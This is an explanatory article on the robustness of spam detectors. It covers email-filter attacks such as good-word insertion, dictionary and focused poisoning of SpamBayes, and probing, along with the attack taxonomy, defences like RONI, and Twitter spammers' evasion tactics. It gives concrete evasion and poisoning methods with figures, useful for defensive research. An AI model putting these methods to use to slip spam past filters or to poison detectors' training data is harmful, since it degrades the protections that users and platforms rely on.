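# Testing social-network spam detectors against adversarial spam: the classes of attack, the experiments and the gaps

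## Spam detectors on social networks and what a robustness test measures

A spam detector on a social network is a classifier, a program that labels each post or account as spam or legitimate. Platforms rely on these programs because of the volume of posts. *A Survey of Spam Detection Methods on Twitter* (Kabakus and Kara, 2017) reports that users of Twitter, called X since July 2023, posted about 500 million messages a day. More recently, X told lawmakers in the United Kingdom that it had suspended around 800 million accounts within 12 months for manipulation and spam, according to TechNave's *X suspended 800 million accounts in a year to combat spam*. That count leaves out the accounts X missed, the number needed to judge its detectors.

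Spammers adapt to detection. Adversarial spam is designed to make a detector err as well as to reach users. A spammer can interfere while the detector is still learning, which is a training-time attack, or disguise spam from a finished detector, which is a test-time attack. A robustness test measures how much such an attack worsens a detector's performance. Researchers had run these tests on email filters, malware detectors and intrusion detection systems, which watch computer networks for break-ins, but Imam (2019), in *A Survey of Attacks Against Twitter Spam Detectors in an Adversarial Environment*, found few comparable studies of social-network spam detectors.

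### Posts, accounts, bots and fakes

Spam has no single definition. In its platform rules, X's *Authenticity* (2025), the company bans content posted "in a bulk, duplicative, irrelevant or unsolicited manner that disrupts people's experience". It separately bans engagement spam, such as trading likes or paying for followers. Researchers need a narrower rule, one they can apply to millions of items, and their rules pick out different things:

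- Spam posts. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2015), in *Statistical Features Based Real-time Detection of Drifted Twitter Spam*, labelled single tweets, and counted a tweet as spam if it contained a malicious link.
- Spam accounts. Yang, Harkreader and Gu, in *Empirical Evaluation and New Design for Fighting Evolving Twitter Spammers*, labelled whole accounts by the share of malicious links among their posts. They did not count ordinary advertisers.
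- Bots. Ferrara (2022), in *Twitter Spam and False Accounts Prevalence, Detection and Characterization*, uses the word for accounts that software controls entirely or for the most part, whatever they post.
- Fake accounts. In Ferrara's survey these are accounts that someone creates to make other accounts look popular. Sellers offer them as followers, and many of them hardly post at all.

Bots and spam accounts overlap only partly. A program that posts advertisements all day is both. A program that posts earthquake warnings is a bot but not a spam account, and X's *Developer Agreement* lists it among the permitted uses of automation. Crowdturfing, the practice of paying people to post, follow or retweet as if spontaneously, produces spam without bots.

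Ferrara also gives a reason why most of the research went into bots. Whether software runs an account is a question of fact, while calling an account a spammer often requires judging what its owner intends. Even so, *Unpacking the Social Media Bot*, a 2018 typology, lists "spam bots", "social bots", "sybils" and several other terms that authors often use imprecisely. Experiments on all four targets bear on spam detection, but each has to be named after the target it tested. A detector that misses disguised fake followers may still catch a phishing link, because it uses different evidence for the two.

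Researchers disagree about whether to define spam by its links. Chen and colleagues defended their link-based rule with a hand check of several hundred spam tweets, of which only a few had no link. *Hunting for Spammers* (2015), a study of Arabic spam on Twitter, objects that the usual definition, a tweet whose link a safe-browsing service would flag, gives a very skewed picture because it leaves out accounts that sell followers, retweets or services. Both observations can be true of the spam each team examined. A robustness result depends on the definition of spam used, so a test on malicious links provides little evidence of how well a detector handles follower sellers.

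### What the detectors read

Blacklists are the simplest family of detectors. They check the address behind a link against a list of known bad addresses, or block an account after enough users complain about it. They identify reported threats precisely but are slow to catch new ones. Imam cites a study in which 90% of victims visited a spam link within its first two days, while blacklists took between four and 20 days to include it. Shortened links cause further trouble because they hide the final address. Platforms still use lists and fixed rules alongside classifiers. According to *Establishing Trust in Crowdsourced Data* (2025), policy teams can update a keyword filter quickly while learned models handle the broader patterns.

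Text-based detectors use the content of posts. Typical features (the measured properties a classifier takes as input) are the words, the number of hashtags, and how closely an account's posts resemble one another. Spammers write the text, so they control all of these features.

Account features describe the sender, and include account age and reputation. Reputation is the number of followers divided by the sum of followers and accounts followed, so it tends to be low for an account that follows thousands of strangers, few of whom follow back. Many detectors combine different families of features. Chen and colleagues classified single tweets using six features of the tweet (its hashtags, mentions, links, characters, digits and retweets) and six of the account that sent it.

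The last group of features uses relations between accounts. Distance is the length of the shortest chain of follow links between sender and receiver. The bi-directional links ratio is the share of the accounts a user follows that follow the user back. Yang and colleagues also used the local clustering coefficient, which is the share of possible links among an account's neighbours that exist. People tend to follow friends and colleagues who know each other, so a spammer who follows strangers has a lower coefficient. Spam accounts and other accounts still overlap considerably on these features. In the data of Yang and colleagues, around 70% of spam accounts had a bi-directional links ratio below 0.2, but so did around 50% of all accounts.

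Kabakus and Kara rate relation features as the hardest to manipulate but too slow to compute for real-time use. Chen and colleagues left them out because of this slowness. The choice matters for robustness because the features that are fast enough to compute for every post as it arrives are mostly ones that a spammer can change.

### From collection to retraining

Researchers build learned detectors in a fairly standard sequence, which Imam sets out for Twitter. They collect posts through the platform's programming interface and turn each post or account into a row of features. They label the rows and split them into a training set, from which the algorithm learns, and a test set, which they hold back to measure the detector's performance. A detector that passes can go into use, and its operators retrain it as spam changes.

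Labelling is the weak point. Yang and colleagues began with 485,721 accounts and checked the links in their posts with Google's Safe Browsing blacklist and a honeypot (here, a virtual machine that opened each link in a real browser and watched for tampering). The blacklist flagged 3,051 accounts with at least one malicious post, and the honeypot flagged 9,634. The team kept the 2,933 accounts in which more than 10% of posts were malicious, spent several days reading them, and ended with 2,060 spam accounts. Any spammer that both checks missed was labelled a normal user.

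Bot research has a sharper dispute over labels. Many studies take their labels from Botometer, a public tool that scores how bot-like a Twitter account appears. Ferrara repeats its developers' statement that researchers have validated it extensively. *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies*, a critique from 2022, argues that such studies have investigated misclassified humans, and calls for researchers to publish the account names so that others can check. That request is reasonable whichever side is right, because a wrong label distorts every error rate that researchers compute from it.

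An outsider can intervene at several points in this sequence. Anyone may post, so a spammer's material can enter the collection. User complaints can influence labels. Kabakus and Kara mention that hoaxers and spammers abused Twitter's old "@spam" reporting account, and X now forbids filing false reports in large numbers. Once the detector is running, the spammer can alter posts and accounts before it sees them. The spammer can also learn something about how the detector decides from a blocked link, a locked account or a demand to solve a puzzle. Imam stresses that spammers do all this through the same channel as legitimate users, so encryption and similar safeguards do not help.

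Retraining a detector means collecting new training data, which an attacker can influence. Chen and colleagues proposed a scheme that adds to the training data every new tweet the current detector classifies as spam, plus 100 uncertain tweets that a person labels. They did not test it against an attacker who writes tweets to get them added to the training data. Research on email filters produced a classification of attacks with three axes, one of which is whether an attack affects the training data or only the finished detector.

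### Error rates and held-out accuracy

Detectors make two kinds of mistake, and robustness tests need both rates:

false negative rate = spam that the detector passes ÷ all spam

false positive rate = legitimate items that the detector flags ÷ all legitimate items

Many papers instead give the detection rate, which is one minus the false negative rate. Older work does not always use these terms in the usual way. For example, Kabakus and Kara at one point describe spammers whom Twitter took for legitimate users as false positives, when they would normally be called false negatives.

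Accuracy, the share of all items labelled correctly, can hide both kinds of error. Chen and colleagues estimated that about 5% of tweets are spam. At that rate, a detector that flags nothing is about 95% accurate but has a false negative rate of 100%.

A deeper problem with measuring accuracy on held-out data, the examples kept back from training, is that it assumes future spam will resemble past spam, and spammers can change what they send. Chen and colleagues trained classifiers on tweets from one day and tested them on that day and the nine that followed. A random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, detected 90% of spam on the first day and under 40% on the ninth. It correctly classified more than 90% of legitimate tweets throughout. No spammer had seen the researchers' classifiers, so the drop was not caused by an attack on them. Spam changed because spammers were responding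 to Twitter's enforcement and because new accounts kept replacing suspended ones, but the experiment does not show how much each contributed.

Their retraining scheme brought the detection rate on the ninth day back above 90%. That rate alone is not enough to judge the scheme, because it does not count legitimate tweets flagged as spam. The F-measure, which combines the detection rate with precision (the share of flagged tweets that really are spam), was only about 80% that day. Since the dataset has equal numbers of spam and legitimate tweets, those rounded figures imply a false positive rate of roughly 35%, against less than 10% before retraining.

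High held-out accuracy can also come from how researchers gathered the data. Hays, Schutzman and colleagues (2023), in *Simplistic Collection and Labeling Practices Limit the Utility of Benchmark Datasets*, studied datasets of bots rather than spam. On one of the most popular, a single yes/no question was enough to separate bots from humans with 98% accuracy. One such question was whether the account had used the word "earthquake", which worked because the human accounts came from an earlier project on natural disasters. The team then trained classifiers on all but one of the datasets and tested them on the one left out. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the correct rates for bots and for humans, where guessing gives 0.5. In seven of ten cases the score was between 0.52 and 0.62. The other three scores were between 0.77 and 0.84, which the researchers attribute to shared data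 or similar collection methods.

*Impression Zombies* (Uehara and Murayama, 2026) reports about 92% accuracy in detecting a recent type of account on X that posts masses of irrelevant material to inflate engagement numbers. That figure, too, describes the accounts as they behaved when the researchers collected them.

### An invented example

Suppose a detector gives each account a score:

score = 2 × URL ratio + 1.5 × mention ratio − reputation

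The detector labels the account as spam if the score is above 1.5. The URL ratio is the share of the account's last 20 posts that contain a link, and the mention ratio is the share that name another user. Real detectors have used all three features, but this formula and every number that follows are invented.

A spam account has links in 10 of its last 20 posts and mentions in all 20. It has 30 followers and follows 970 accounts, so its reputation is 0.03. Its score is 2 × 0.5 + 1.5 × 1 − 0.03 = 2.47, and the detector catches it. If the owner cuts the mentions to 6 posts in 20, the score falls to 1 + 0.45 − 0.03 = 1.42, and the account passes even though it still has all its links.

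Seven mentions would also have evaded the detector (1.495), but eight would not (1.57). Buying followers would have been a poor substitute, because an account with 8,730 followers and mentions in every post has a reputation of 0.9 but still scores 1.6. Cutting mentions also reduces the spam's reach. On Twitter a mention notifies the person named, and 14 of every 20 posts no longer do this. A good test reports this loss too, because spam that passes the detector but reaches nobody is of little use to the attacker.

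Suppose 1,000 spam accounts all cut mentions in this way while 1,000 legitimate accounts stay the same.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Spam accounts caught | 900 | 350 |
| Spam accounts passed | 100 | 650 |
| False negative rate | 10% | 65% |
| Legitimate accounts flagged | 20 | 20 |
| False positive rate | 2% | 2% |
| Accuracy | 94% | 66.5% |

The robustness result is the rise of 55 percentage points in the false negative rate, which could not have been inferred from the 94% accuracy on unaltered accounts. A fair comparison uses the same detector, threshold and set of accounts in both runs. Otherwise the defender could lower the threshold to 1.2 in the second run and catch the account that scored 1.42, without reporting how many more legitimate users the detector now flags.

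Poisoning, a training-time attack that adds or alters training examples, needs a different comparison. The experimenter trains the same algorithm once on clean data and once on data that include the attacker's examples, then tests both versions on the same unaltered accounts. Poisoning can also change the false positive rate, and an attacker who wanted to make the service unusable for legitimate users would try to raise that rate from 2%.

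## How attacks on email filters were classified, 2004–2014

The terms that researchers use for attacks on spam detectors come largely from work on email filters between 2004 and 2014. Spammers padded messages with harmless words and broke up suspicious words with punctuation, and filter designers responded to each trick as it appeared. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, argued that this differs from ordinary drift in the data. Learning methods that cope with drift allow for spam that changes over time, but not for spam that changes because of the filter.

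### Classification as a game

Dalvi and colleagues worked with naive Bayes, then the standard method for email filters. In simplified form, it gives every word a weight and adds up the weights of the words in a message:

score = log (P(spam) ÷ P(legitimate)) + the sum, over the words, of log (P(word | spam) ÷ P(word | legitimate))

P(word | spam) is the share of spam that contains the word. A word that occurs in 2% of spam and 20% of legitimate mail has a weight of log 0.1, or about −2.3, so it makes a message look more legitimate. The filter labels a message as spam if its score is above a threshold.

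In the game, the spammer gains 20 points for each spam message that passes and loses one point for each added word. The spammer looks for the fewest added words that bring the score below the threshold, and leaves the message alone if adding them would lose more points than passing would gain. The filter's owner then adjusts the filter. For each incoming message, the adjusted filter adds up the probabilities of all the original spam messages that the spammer would have turned into it. The filter therefore becomes suspicious of messages that look like well-disguised spam.

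The team tested this on 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. The ordinary filter missed 94 spam messages before the attack and all 481 after it. The adjusted filter missed 93 and flagged no legitimate mail. It did worse when the spammer replaced words with synonyms, missing 164 spam messages, while the ordinary filter missed 408.

These results depend on strong assumptions: each player knows the other's costs, the spammer knows the filter's weights, nobody has tampered with the training data, and the spammer plays perfectly against the old filter without suspecting that there is a new one. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010), in *The security of machine learning*, add that if the spammer changes nothing, the adjusted filter mislabels some messages that the original would have labelled correctly. When Dalvi and colleagues let the game continue,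 it did not reach a stable state. Words that had looked legitimate became signs of spam once the spammer used them, so the spammer dropped them, and a round later they looked legitimate again.

### Good words and test messages

Real spammers rarely know a filter's weights. In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), Lowd and Meek measured how well a spammer could do without them. In a good-word attack, the spammer adds words typical of legitimate mail. The attack is passive if the spammer guesses the words, and active if the spammer finds them by sending test messages to the filter and seeing which it blocks. Sending inputs to learn how a detector decides is called probing.

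The researchers trained two filters, one using naive Bayes and the other maximum entropy, on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled. Maximum entropy also adds up word weights, but chooses them to predict the labels as well as possible. Both filters blocked 10% of legitimate mail. The researchers attributed this high rate partly to users' labelling mistakes. They then estimated how many words would get half of the blocked spam through.

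Adding random dictionary words made spam more likely to be caught, probably because so much spam already contained them. Common English words helped the spammer, but about 850 to 2,100 of them were needed. The best passive method used words that were common in ordinary English text but rare in a public archive of spam.

In the active attack, the spammer changes a legitimate message into a spam message one word at a time until the filter's label flips. Adding a single word to the resulting borderline message then shows whether the filter counts that word toward spam or toward legitimate mail. A longer search also finds the words with the largest weights.

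| Attack | Words needed, naive Bayes (test messages) | Words needed, maximum entropy (test messages) |
|---|---|---|
| Passive, best word list | 112 (0) | 149 (0) |
| Active, first good words found | 59 (3,083) | 20 (4,262) |
| Active, best good words | 29 (61,982) | 9 (68,987) |

Before any attack, the maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam than the naive Bayes filter, but it was easier to defeat by active attack because it gave some words very large weights. Whether 60,000 test messages are worth sending depends on the spammer's business. Lowd and Meek think it would be reasonable to send 100,000 to get 10 million messages through, while even 10,000 might be too many if the filter protects only 1,000 accounts.

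A companion paper turned the question into a formal problem. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, gave every possible message x a cost a(x), which rises as x departs from the message the spammer would ideally send. The spammer wants the cheapest message that the filter passes:

minimal cost = the minimum of a(x) over all x that the filter labels legitimate

The spammer starts with one spam message and one legitimate message, and can ask the filter to label others. The researchers call a filter learnable by reverse engineering if the number of messages the spammer needs labeled grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. The spammer does not need a complete copy of the filter. For filters that add up weights for the presence or absence of words, they proved that when all changes to a message count equally, the spammer can always find a version that gets through with at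 most twice the minimum number of changes.

In simulations, the spammer did better than the proof guarantees. At least half of the successful runs ended within 17% of the minimal cost, and none ended more than 50% above it. With a list of 23,000 words, the median run needed 261,000 queries against naive Bayes and 119,000 against maximum entropy. With only the 1,000 most common words, these figures fell to 25,000 and 10,000. The search could not start in 16.3% of the naive Bayes runs and 27.6% of the maximum entropy runs, because changing words in the message body never changed the label. The approach also assumes that the spammer knows which features matter and can change them at will, which Lowd and Meek acknowledge is an idealisation.

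### Poisoned training data

A spammer who can influence the training data can change the filter itself. Barreno and colleagues summarise an early attack of this kind, which Newsome, Karp and Song described in 2006 and called a red herring attack. Its target was Polygraph, a detector of worms, which are programs that spread themselves between computers. Polygraph learned signatures (patterns for recognising a worm) from samples of malicious traffic. The attacker puts the same irrelevant features into every sample Polygraph learns from, so the signature requires those features. The attacker then leaves them out, and the detector misses the worm.

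Newsome and colleagues also suggested the reverse attack, adding features of normal traffic to malicious samples so that the detector blocks normal traffic. A similar attack had already worked on email. Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) reports two tests in which common words made a filter flag more legitimate mail, reducing its precision from 84% to 67% in one test and from 94% to 84% in the other.

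In 2008 Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, tried this systematically on SpamBayes, a free filter with more than 700,000 downloads. SpamBayes gives each word w a score between 0 (legitimate) and 1 (spam). Before smoothing, the score is:

P(w) = N_H × N_S(w) ÷ (N_H × N_S(w) + N_S × N_H(w))

N_S and N_H are the numbers of spam and legitimate messages in the training data, and N_S(w) and N_H(w) are the numbers of each that contain the word. Suppose there are 1,000 of each, and the word occurs in 20 spam messages and 200 legitimate ones. Its score is 20,000 ÷ (20,000 + 200,000) = 0.09. The attacker sends 100 messages that contain the word, and the defender adds them to the training data as spam. N_S becomes 1,100 and N_S(w) becomes 120, so the score rises to 120,000 ÷ (120,000 + 220,000) = 0.35.

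The attack works only if the defender labels the attack messages as spam and trains the filter on them. If the defender had labelled the same 100 messages as legitimate, the score would have fallen to 0.07. Nelson and colleagues consider the spam label realistic because the attack messages are spam. A defender who retrains on all incoming mail will include them, but one who retrains only on the filter's mistakes will include them only if the current filter misclassifies them.

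A score of 0.35 still counts slightly in a message's favour, but the attacker can raise thousands of word scores at once. SpamBayes smooths the scores, pulling those of rarely seen words towards a preset value, then combines up to 150 of the most informative ones into a score for the message. By default it labels a message legitimate up to 0.15, spam above 0.9 and "unsure" in between. The attack raises the scores of rare words most. In the example above, a word found in ten legitimate messages and no spam would go from 0 to 0.90 before smoothing. But rare words are also less likely to appear in the mail the attacker wants blocked, as Huang, Joseph and colleagues (2011) note in *Adversarial Machine Learning*.

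The dictionary attack puts a whole vocabulary into each attack message. The researchers began with 10,000 training messages, half of them spam, and added 101 attack messages, about 1% of the total. When each attack message contained 90,000 words from Usenet discussion groups, the filter misclassified 36% of legitimate mail. A standard English dictionary did less damage because it lacks slang and common misspellings. The attacker sends much more text than the 1% figure suggests, because each message is so long. At 2% of messages, the attack mail contained more than six times as many words as all the original mail.

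The focused attack targets one message that the attacker expects to be sent, such as a competitor's bid for a contract. The attacker guesses some of its words and sends spam that contains them. With 300 attack messages added to a 5,000-message inbox, guessing 30% of the words was enough to change the label of 60% of the target messages. The 300 messages are 6% of the original training mail, not 16% as Nelson and colleagues state. With 100 attack messages and half of the words guessed, the filter misclassified the target 32% of the time.

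In 1993, Kearns and Li proved a limit on how much poisoning a learner can tolerate. An attacker who controls a share β of the training data can in general prevent a learner from reliably reaching an error rate of ε if β is at least ε ÷ (1 + ε). For a target error of 1%, that is just under 1% of the data. This worst-case result cannot be used to predict how far any particular filter will degrade.

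### The three axes

Barreno and colleagues had published a first version of their classification in 2006, and in 2010 they used it to sort the attacks described so far. It has three axes:

- Influence. Causative attacks are training-time attacks, and exploratory attacks are test-time attacks.
- Security violation. An integrity attack gets spam through, and an availability attack makes the filter unusable, usually by causing it to block legitimate mail. Huang and colleagues added privacy violations, in which the attacker extracts confidential information from the filter.
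- Specificity. A targeted attack concerns one message or a few, and an indiscriminate attack concerns a broad class of them. This axis is a continuous scale.

The table gives an email example for each combination of timing and goal. The privacy examples are invented, and the others follow scenarios from the 2008 and 2010 papers.

| | Training-time attack | Test-time attack |
|---|---|---|
| Integrity | A spammer sends harmless mail containing the words of a future advertisement, so that the filter learns to pass them. | A spammer replaces typical spam words with less common synonyms. |
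| Availability | A contractor sends spam full of words from a rival's bids, so that the filter learns to block the bids. | An attacker sends spam under the victim's address, and the bounced messages and angry replies bury the victim's real mail. |
| Privacy | An attacker puts a suspected project name into some spam. If the retrained filter still does not treat the name as a sign of spam, legitimate mail has probably used it. | An attacker sends test messages with possible project names to see which ones the filter associates with a company's legitimate mail. |

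The training-time integrity attack depends on its messages being labelled legitimate, rather than spam as in the dictionary attack. In an example from Barreno and colleagues, the sales pitch "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" contains the same words as the harmless "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" A filter that only counts words cannot tell them apart, so it will learn to pass the sales pitch if the defender has added enough of the harmless version to the training data as legitimate mail.

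The test-time availability example fits the scheme less well, because the victim's inbox can fill up without the filter making a mistake. Barreno and colleagues found few attacks of this kind on the learning part of a system. They suspect that an attacker who cannot influence training has easier ways to disrupt a service, such as sending many messages with images to a filter that analyses images slowly.

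The two attacks on SpamBayes are both training-time availability attacks, but they differ in specificity, since the dictionary attack is indiscriminate and the focused attack is targeted. A focused attack that blocks one important bid barely affects the false positive rate, so the experimenter has to measure how often the attack succeeds on its chosen targets instead.

### From classification to evaluation

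The three axes do not specify how much the attacker knows or can do. Biggio, Fumera and Roli extended the framework into a procedure for evaluating a classifier's security. The evaluator states the attacker's goal, knowledge and capability, simulates a matching attack, and plots the classifier's performance against the attack's strength. Imam, whose survey later applied the framework to Twitter, adds a final step of investigating possible defences.

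The attacker's goal is defined by the axes of security violation and specificity. The attacker's knowledge can be complete (a white-box attack), partial (grey-box) or absent (black-box). Capability covers whether attackers can reach the training data, how much of it they control and which features they can change.

In a dictionary attack, for example, the attacker tries to make the filter block legitimate mail in general. The attacker knows only what language the victim uses and can write the bodies of messages but not their headers. The defender then trains the filter on these messages as spam. Strength is the share of training messages that come from the attacker, which Nelson and colleagues varied from 0.1% to 10%. Performance is the share of legitimate mail that the filter misclassifies. For a good-word attack, strength would be the number of added words, and performance would be the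 false negative rate.

At zero attack strength, the plot shows the detector's ordinary result on held-out data. A detector that does better than another at this point can do worse as the attack gets stronger. Of the two Hotmail filters, the one that missed less spam before the attack took fewer added words to defeat. The curve also depends on what the evaluator assumes about the attacker. If the evaluator assumes that the attacker can only guess words, the curve is little help in predicting how the detector would perform against an attacker who can send test messages.

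### Defences and their limits

Frequent retraining was the only effective remedy Lowd and Meek found for good-word attacks. In their test, the active attacks reduced the amount of spam blocked by 63–87% for naive Bayes and by more than 99% for maximum entropy. After retraining on messages that contained the added words, both filters blocked about as much spam as before the attack. However, the spammer did not look for new words after the retraining. Lowd and Meek "assume (and hope!)" that defenders can retrain faster than spammers can search. Retraining also gives attackers another chance to poison the training data.

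Reject-on-negative-impact (RONI) screens training data for poisoned messages. The defender trains one filter on a small base set and another on the same set plus the message being checked, then tests both on a separate set of labelled messages. If the added message causes substantially more errors, the defender leaves it out of the training data. Nelson and colleagues used base sets of 20 messages and test sets of 50, and averaged the results over five trials. Each dictionary-attack message reduced the number of legitimate messages classified correctly by an average of at least 6.8, while each ordinary spam message reduced it by at most 4.4. A cut-off between these values rejected all the attack messages and none of the 120 ordinary spam messages.

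RONI failed against the focused attack. A focused message damages the classification of one future email that is not in the defender's test set, so the message looks harmless. RONI also requires repeated training for every candidate message. On the SpamBayes mailing list, Justin Mason nonetheless suggested implementing it against the less targeted attack. Van Gasse (2008), in *interesting paper*, replied that he thought he already did something similar by intuition when training his filter by hand.

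Nelson and colleagues also tried resetting the thresholds after each round of training, reasoning that poison raises the scores of spam and legitimate mail together. The filter no longer labelled any legitimate mail as spam. But it labelled almost all spam as "unsure" even when only 1% of the training mail was poisoned, so users would still have had to sort through it.

A defender can hinder probing by randomising the filter's answers. If the filter gives a wrong label at random 10% of the time, a single test message is less reliable, but the spammer can send the same message five times and take the majority answer, which is wrong less than 1% of the time if the errors are independent. Adding noise only near the borderline causes fewer errors elsewhere, but Lowd and Meek point out that the spammer could then find the borderline by looking for inconsistent answers. Both methods also cause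 the filter to mislabel some ordinary mail. Barreno and colleagues conclude that randomisation makes the attacker work harder to get the information but doesn't remove it, and they expect it to be suitable in only a few situations.

The remaining option is to hide the detector or mislead the attacker about it, which researchers call disinformation. A defender can keep the training data and the choice of features secret, stop returning bounce messages, block remote images that reveal whether someone has opened an email, or send false feedback. Barreno and colleagues object that training data have to resemble real mail, which outsiders can observe, and that no defender can close every feedback channel. A spammer with an account behind the filter can check whether a test message arrives. Secrecy also does little against passive attacks. The spammer who got half of the blocked spam past the naive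 Bayes filter with 112 words used only public text collections and sent no test messages.

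## How spammers on Twitter adapted to detection, 2009–2017

Researchers who attacked email filters designed the attacks themselves, so they knew what each attacker could see and change. Research on Twitter spam began with real spammers, whose methods researchers had to work out from posts, accounts and prices.

### Slow blacklists and hidden links

Grier, Thomas and colleagues (2010), in *@spam*, collected more than 200 million tweets with links during one month in early 2010. They followed 25 million links and checked the pages against Google Safe Browsing and two lists built for email spam, URIBL and Joewein. About 8% of the links led to a listed page. When the researchers opened a sample of links and judged the pages themselves, they classed 26% as spam. The lists therefore covered less than a third of what the researchers considered spam, though part of the gap may come from the researchers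 using a wider definition.

The team then checked when each list had added the links. Google took 25 days to add malware links and nine to add phishing links, while URIBL took 22 days and Joewein four. Spam links received 80% of their clicks on the first day. In a smaller test, the company Errata Security (2010) ran the same tweeted links through Safe Browsing twice, a week apart, and the number flagged rose from 1,250 to 1,741.

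More than 80% of the spam links were shortened, and some passed through two shortening services in a row. For those, a filter that checked only the first two addresses would have missed the listed page. Twitter's 140-character limit gave everyone a reason to shorten a link once, but shortening it again saves no further space, so double shortening is better evidence that the spammer was hiding something.

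### Stolen, disposable and bought accounts

Many of the accounts that sent spam belonged to victims. Grier and colleagues looked for accounts that posted at regular seconds or minutes, or that repeated the same text or link. Most of the accounts that had sent spam did neither, and the team concluded that criminals had taken over up to 80% of them. This figure could be too high, because a spammer who varied both timing and wording would also have shown neither pattern. The team also gave a test account's password to a phishing site. The account then advertised phishing and other scams, using links that more than 20,000 other users had tweeted. In *Consequences of Connectivity* (2014), Thomas, Li and colleagues later identified 14 million victims of account theft on Twitter.

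A stolen account comes with age, followers and a history of ordinary posts. A detector that uses account features therefore gets the same values as it would from a carefully disguised spam account, even though the thief has done nothing to disguise the stolen one.

*Suspended Accounts in Retrospect* (Thomas, Grier and colleagues, 2011) examined seven months of Twitter spam from accounts that Twitter had suspended. The figures below come from *The Role of the Underground Economy in Social Network Spam and Abuse* (Thomas, 2013). Twitter suspended 77% of these accounts within a day of their first tweet and 92% within three days. Some accounts sent a burst of spam before Twitter stopped them, while others lasted much longer by sending little each day. Most made no attempt to look popular, and 89% had fewer than ten followers. About 12% sat unused for over a week before their first tweet, which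 let their owners stockpile accounts. Since the sample contains only accounts that Twitter caught, it cannot show how quickly Twitter caught spammers in general.

Spammers could also buy accounts. *Trafficking Fraudulent Accounts* (Thomas, McCoy and colleagues, 2013), by researchers from several universities and Twitter, examined how sellers registered these accounts, using accounts the team bought over repeated purchases. Twitter's defences against mass registration included IP address checks, CAPTCHAs and email confirmation. Of the sellers the team bought from repeatedly, all but one kept finding new IP addresses. This is strong evidence that the sellers were adapting to a defence, because new addresses are a nuisance to obtain and do not bring the spam any readers.

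### Tactics for looking normal

Yang, Harkreader and Gu (2011), in *Die Free or Live Hard?*, concentrated on evasion. They ran three published detectors on the spam accounts they had labelled and studied the ones that the detectors missed. They describe four tactics:

- Gaining followers. Spammers bought them, exchanged them with other users or created fake accounts to follow their own. Eight websites charged between half a cent and five cents per follower.
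- Posting more tweets. Software did this automatically, and it made an account look active.
- Mixing in normal tweets. One spammer posted a famous quotation between links to phishing sites, which lowered the share of posts with links.
- Varying the wording. A tool called Spinbot could turn a few messages into hundreds with the same meaning, so that a check for duplicates would not find them.

These services show that the tactics were available. To show that spammers used them widely, the team compared the missed accounts with all the spam accounts. The missed accounts had more followers and tweets, and in both respects were more like Twitter accounts in general. The researchers took this as a sign that many spammers were pretending to be legitimate.

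The comparison doesn't fully support that conclusion. The detectors used these or closely related features, so the accounts they missed would probably look normal on those features even if no spammer had bought followers. The researchers acknowledge that some of the accounts may also have been stolen. Spammers also have reasons besides evasion to want followers. Among spam links that received any clicks, Grier and colleagues found a correlation of 0.74 between clicks and the sender's number of followers. Varied wording is more convincing evidence of evasion, because spammers have little reason to send the same offer in hundreds of versions except to get past a filter.

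### Rating a feature by the cost of evading it

Yang and colleagues proposed a way to judge a feature before spammers respond to it. They defined its robustness as:

R(F) = C(F) − P(F)

C(F) is a spammer's cost of evading feature F, and P(F) is the profit from evading it. If R(F) is well above zero, evasion isn't worth the money.

Take the ratio of accounts followed to followers. Suppose a detector flags any account whose ratio is above a threshold T. A spammer who follows N accounts needs N ÷ T followers. If a follower costs c and each followed account brings in a profit of p, then:

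R = (N ÷ T) × c − N × p

With T = 1 and N = 2,000, the spammer needs 2,000 followers, which would have cost between $9.80 and $98 at the prices the team found. Evasion therefore pays if each followed account brings in more than about half a cent at the cheapest seller's price, or about five cents at the most expensive seller's. To stay within a 10% threshold for the share of posts with links, the spammer must add nine harmless posts for every malicious one, which software can do at almost no cost.

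The researchers rated 24 features in this way:

| Rating | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 14 | Number of followers, share of posts with links, similarity of tweets, speed of following others |
| Medium | 6 | Ratio of accounts followed to followers, bi-directional links ratio, share of posts sent by unregistered applications |
| High | 4 | Account age, local clustering coefficient, betweenness centrality, accounts followed ÷ median followers of those accounts |

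They had designed ten of these features themselves, including three of the four rated high. Betweenness centrality measures how many of the shortest chains of follow links between other accounts pass through a given account. A spammer who follows strangers at random raises this number by connecting people who are otherwise largely unconnected. To lower it, the spammer would have to choose whom to follow much more carefully and would reach fewer victims.

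The last feature in the table is harder to manipulate because it uses a median instead of a mean. If an account follows five people with 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 followers, both the mean and the median are 30. If it also follows a celebrity with a million followers, the mean jumps to about 167,000 but the median only rises to 35. To raise the median substantially, a spammer would have to follow about as many popular accounts as ordinary ones, and celebrities are poor targets for spam.

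Some ratings are less convincing. Yang and colleagues rated account age as high because nobody can change a creation date and because old accounts were expensive. Their example is a bid of $1,550 for an account with more than 1,390 followers, but that price also covers the followers, and a spammer can register accounts and wait. They rated posts by unregistered applications on the assumption that a spammer would otherwise have to post by hand through the website. Twitter attached the identifying label only to unregistered applications, so registering one might have been an easier way to avoid the label.

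The formula also treats features one at a time. Buying followers changes an account's follower count, ratio and reputation together, so evading a whole detector may cost much less than the sum of the costs for each feature. In a longer 2013 version of the study, Yang and colleagues call the model a first attempt. They had no measurements of spammers' profits, the cost of a lost account, or the behaviour that led Twitter to suspend an account. The ratings are therefore informed judgements rather than calculated values of R(F). The idea that some features cost more to change than others was still useful, and later researchers built such costs into the training of detectors.

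### How much the new features helped

In the 2011 experiment, the three earlier detectors caught between 51% and 73% of spam accounts at best, while a detector with the new features caught 85%. The 2013 version used all the labelled spam accounts and 20,000 others, and compared the new detector with four earlier ones, the best of which caught 78%.

The team also trained the same algorithms with and without the ten new features. Adding the features raised a random forest's detection rate from 73.7% to 84.8% and lowered its false positive rate from 1.3% to 0.4%. However, the spammers in the data had acted before anyone published the features, so the experiment did not test whether spammers who knew about them could evade detection.

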